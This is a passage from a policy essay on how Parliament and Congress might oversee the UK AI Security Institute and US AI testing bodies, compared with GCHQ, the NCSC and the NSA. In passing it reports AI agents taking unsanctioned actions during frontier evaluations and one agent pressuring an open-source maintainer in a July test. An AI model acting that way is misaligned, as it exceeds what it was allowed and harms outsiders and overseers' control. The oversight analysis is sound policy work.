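The intelligence body most similar to AISI is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations protect themselves from cyber-attacks. The NCSC relies on GCHQ's legal power to advise on protecting information, which now extends to advising private organisations and the public. The three permitted purposes apply to GCHQ's signals work but not to this advisory work.

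The NCSC mostly persuades people to act. After AI agents carried out unsanctioned actions during tests, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, used *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* in August 2026 to call for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He could not order a developer to adopt any of these measures. In October the government asked the NCSC, AISI and the culture department to jointly develop ways of responding to such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

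The ISC oversees the NCSC because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. It does not oversee AISI, although AISI and the NCSC both advise the government and neither can give orders to companies. Britain therefore assigns oversight partly by the organisation a team belongs to rather than by what the team does.

MI5 has now involved AISI more directly in intelligence work. In October its director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that will draw on expertise from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency, according to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Egyptian news report citing Politico. The centre will assess threats, and ministers will decide how to respond. Because the ISC oversees MI5, it should be able to examine how the centre uses AISI's findings, but the committee will have less access to the tests behind them.

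### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

The NSA has run an Artificial Intelligence Security Center since 2023. The center advises companies and government agencies on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and in 2024 it published such guidance with the NCSC and other allied agencies. CAISI studies a wider range of dangers, including what a model can help an attacker do. This division became less clear in June 2026, when President Trump's order gave the NSA a leading role in measuring models' cyber capabilities.

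The House bill would require CAISSI's director to consult members of the intelligence community. This makes sense for the weapons tests, because a tester needs to know what hostile groups are trying to build. But the bill requires only consultation, and it does not specify who decides if the NSA wants a finding kept secret and the director wants to publish it.

Trump went further on 4 October by creating the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring, they have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due in early February 2027.

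The force coordinates policy and is not an intelligence agency. Clayton's position in it does not give him new legal power over developers or make CAISSI part of the intelligence community. It could still make oversight harder, because the four leaders normally answer to different congressional committees. The duty to inform the intelligence committees covers intelligence activities, so if Clayton, on behalf of the force, asked a developer to delay a launch, his lawyers could argue that the request was technology policy, and the committees might not be told.

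### Whether weaker powers justify lighter oversight

The argument for overseeing AISI more lightly than GCHQ starts with the fact that developers consent to AISI's testing. Judicial commissioners approve GCHQ's warrants because the people it spies on cannot refuse or defend themselves, whereas developers can refuse AISI and have lawyers to negotiate the terms. A commissioner would have nothing to approve when Anthropic voluntarily gives AISI a model.

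Developers' consent also lets AISI do work that spying could not easily replace. The Indian Express reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after the company announced the model. GCHQ would almost certainly have damaged Britain's most important intelligence partnership by hacking an American company for the same information. If heavier oversight made developers less willing to cooperate, Britain could lose this valuable access.

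The developer consents only for itself, which weakens this argument. The open-source maintainer whom an AI agent pressured during AISI's July test had not consented. A patient would not have consented either if their hospital bought a model after AISI found a serious flaw in it and kept the finding secret. A test that goes wrong or a result that officials conceal can harm people outside the developer, even if no one uses coercive power.

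Intelligence agencies need special oversight for two reasons. They intrude on people without permission, which calls for warrants and a tribunal. They also work in secret, which keeps journalists, researchers and ordinary committees from checking them, so someone with access to the secrets has to do it. AISI and CAISI do not intrude on people without permission, but they do work in secret when they run classified tests. They therefore do not need a judge to approve each test, but people with clearance should examine their secret work.

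AISI is small and has published far more than GCHQ ever will, which is a good reason to leave overseeing its published research to the usual select committees and auditors. That reason does not apply to a classified weapons test, which those committees may never hear about.

### The dispute over security teams in ordinary departments

The ISC has argued for years that security work is escaping proper scrutiny as the government moves it into ordinary departments. The Justice and Security Act lets the committee oversee this work only if a memorandum of understanding between the committee and the prime minister lists it. In its explanatory notes to the act, the government promised that the memorandum would, over time, include "substantively all" of central government's intelligence and security activities.

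The main example from the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the Investment Security Unit, which the government set up in the business department to examine foreign takeovers that might threaten national security. The unit relies on classified information. According to the ISC's *Annual Report 2021–2022* (2022), the government wanted the business select committee to oversee the unit. The House of Lords repeatedly amended the bill to give the ISC this role, but the government used its majority in the Commons to remove the amendments.

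In January 2022 the national security adviser told the chairman of the Intelligence and Security Committee that the government did not feel bound by a minister's 2012 promise to Parliament. The committee called this "genuinely troubling" and replied that select committees are not equipped to handle classified material.

The government gave a fuller answer in December 2023, in a prime minister's statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 5th December 2023* (2023). The prime minister cited existing guidance that classification is not a reason to withhold information from select committees, and agreed procedures for sharing it. This is a fair reply to the claim that ordinary committees can never see secrets, but the government controls those procedures, and a committee can ask about a classified project only if it knows the project exists.

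The ISC also has an institutional interest in expanding its remit. Its claim that only it can do this work needs some qualification, because it acknowledges that the National Audit Office and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office regularly see classified material. The National Audit Office could examine how AISI manages its classified tests, although it would need technical help to judge the science.

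AISI closely fits the ISC's complaint. The committee's website lists the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, among the bodies it oversees, but does not list AISI. Moving AISI to the Cabinet Office did not change this, because the ISC oversees two parts of that department, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, and has no general authority over the rest.

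#### Why adding AISI to the list would not be enough

The prime minister and the ISC could add AISI's classified work to the memorandum without new legislation. They have an opportunity to do so, because a minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament in April 2026 that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the memorandum (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). The new text should cover only AISI's classified work. Otherwise, ministers could tell other committees that questions about AISI were a matter for the ISC, and the public would learn less than before.

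The ISC would also need more capacity. It held 35 full meetings in the two years to March 2025 but made only one visit to the intelligence agencies and departments it oversees. Britain had no ISC for more than six months after Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. In its latest annual report, the committee wrote that gaps in its remit and problems with staffing and governance had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions.

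Some of those problems involve AISI's new host, the Cabinet Office, which has controlled the Intelligence and Security Committee's staff and resources even though the committee oversees parts of the department. The committee objected that an overseer should not "sit within, and be beholden to" an organisation it oversees (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). Jarvis said in April that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the committee's request for more money and was discussing a better arrangement. If the committee takes on AISI before it has independent staff, AISI's parent department will be paying the people who check AISI's secrets.

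Even an imperfect committee can influence policy when it sees classified evidence. In 2023 the UK government proposed letting another minister approve the interception of an MP's messages whenever the prime minister was "unavailable". Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned the agencies in private and helped persuade the government to allow this only when the prime minister is unable to decide, for example because of illness or a lack of secure communications. The government also limited the substitutes to five ministers who know how warrants work. Without access to the agencies' evidence, a committee would have struggled to judge how much flexibility the agencies needed.

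The United States could close its oversight gap more easily. The House bill would let CAISSI run classified evaluations, but CAISSI's annual report would go only to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The intelligence committees would hear about the NSA's part in a joint test but might not hear about CAISSI's. Congress could require CAISSI to send both intelligence committees a classified annex with the results of its weapons tests. The science and commerce committees would still oversee the rest of its work.
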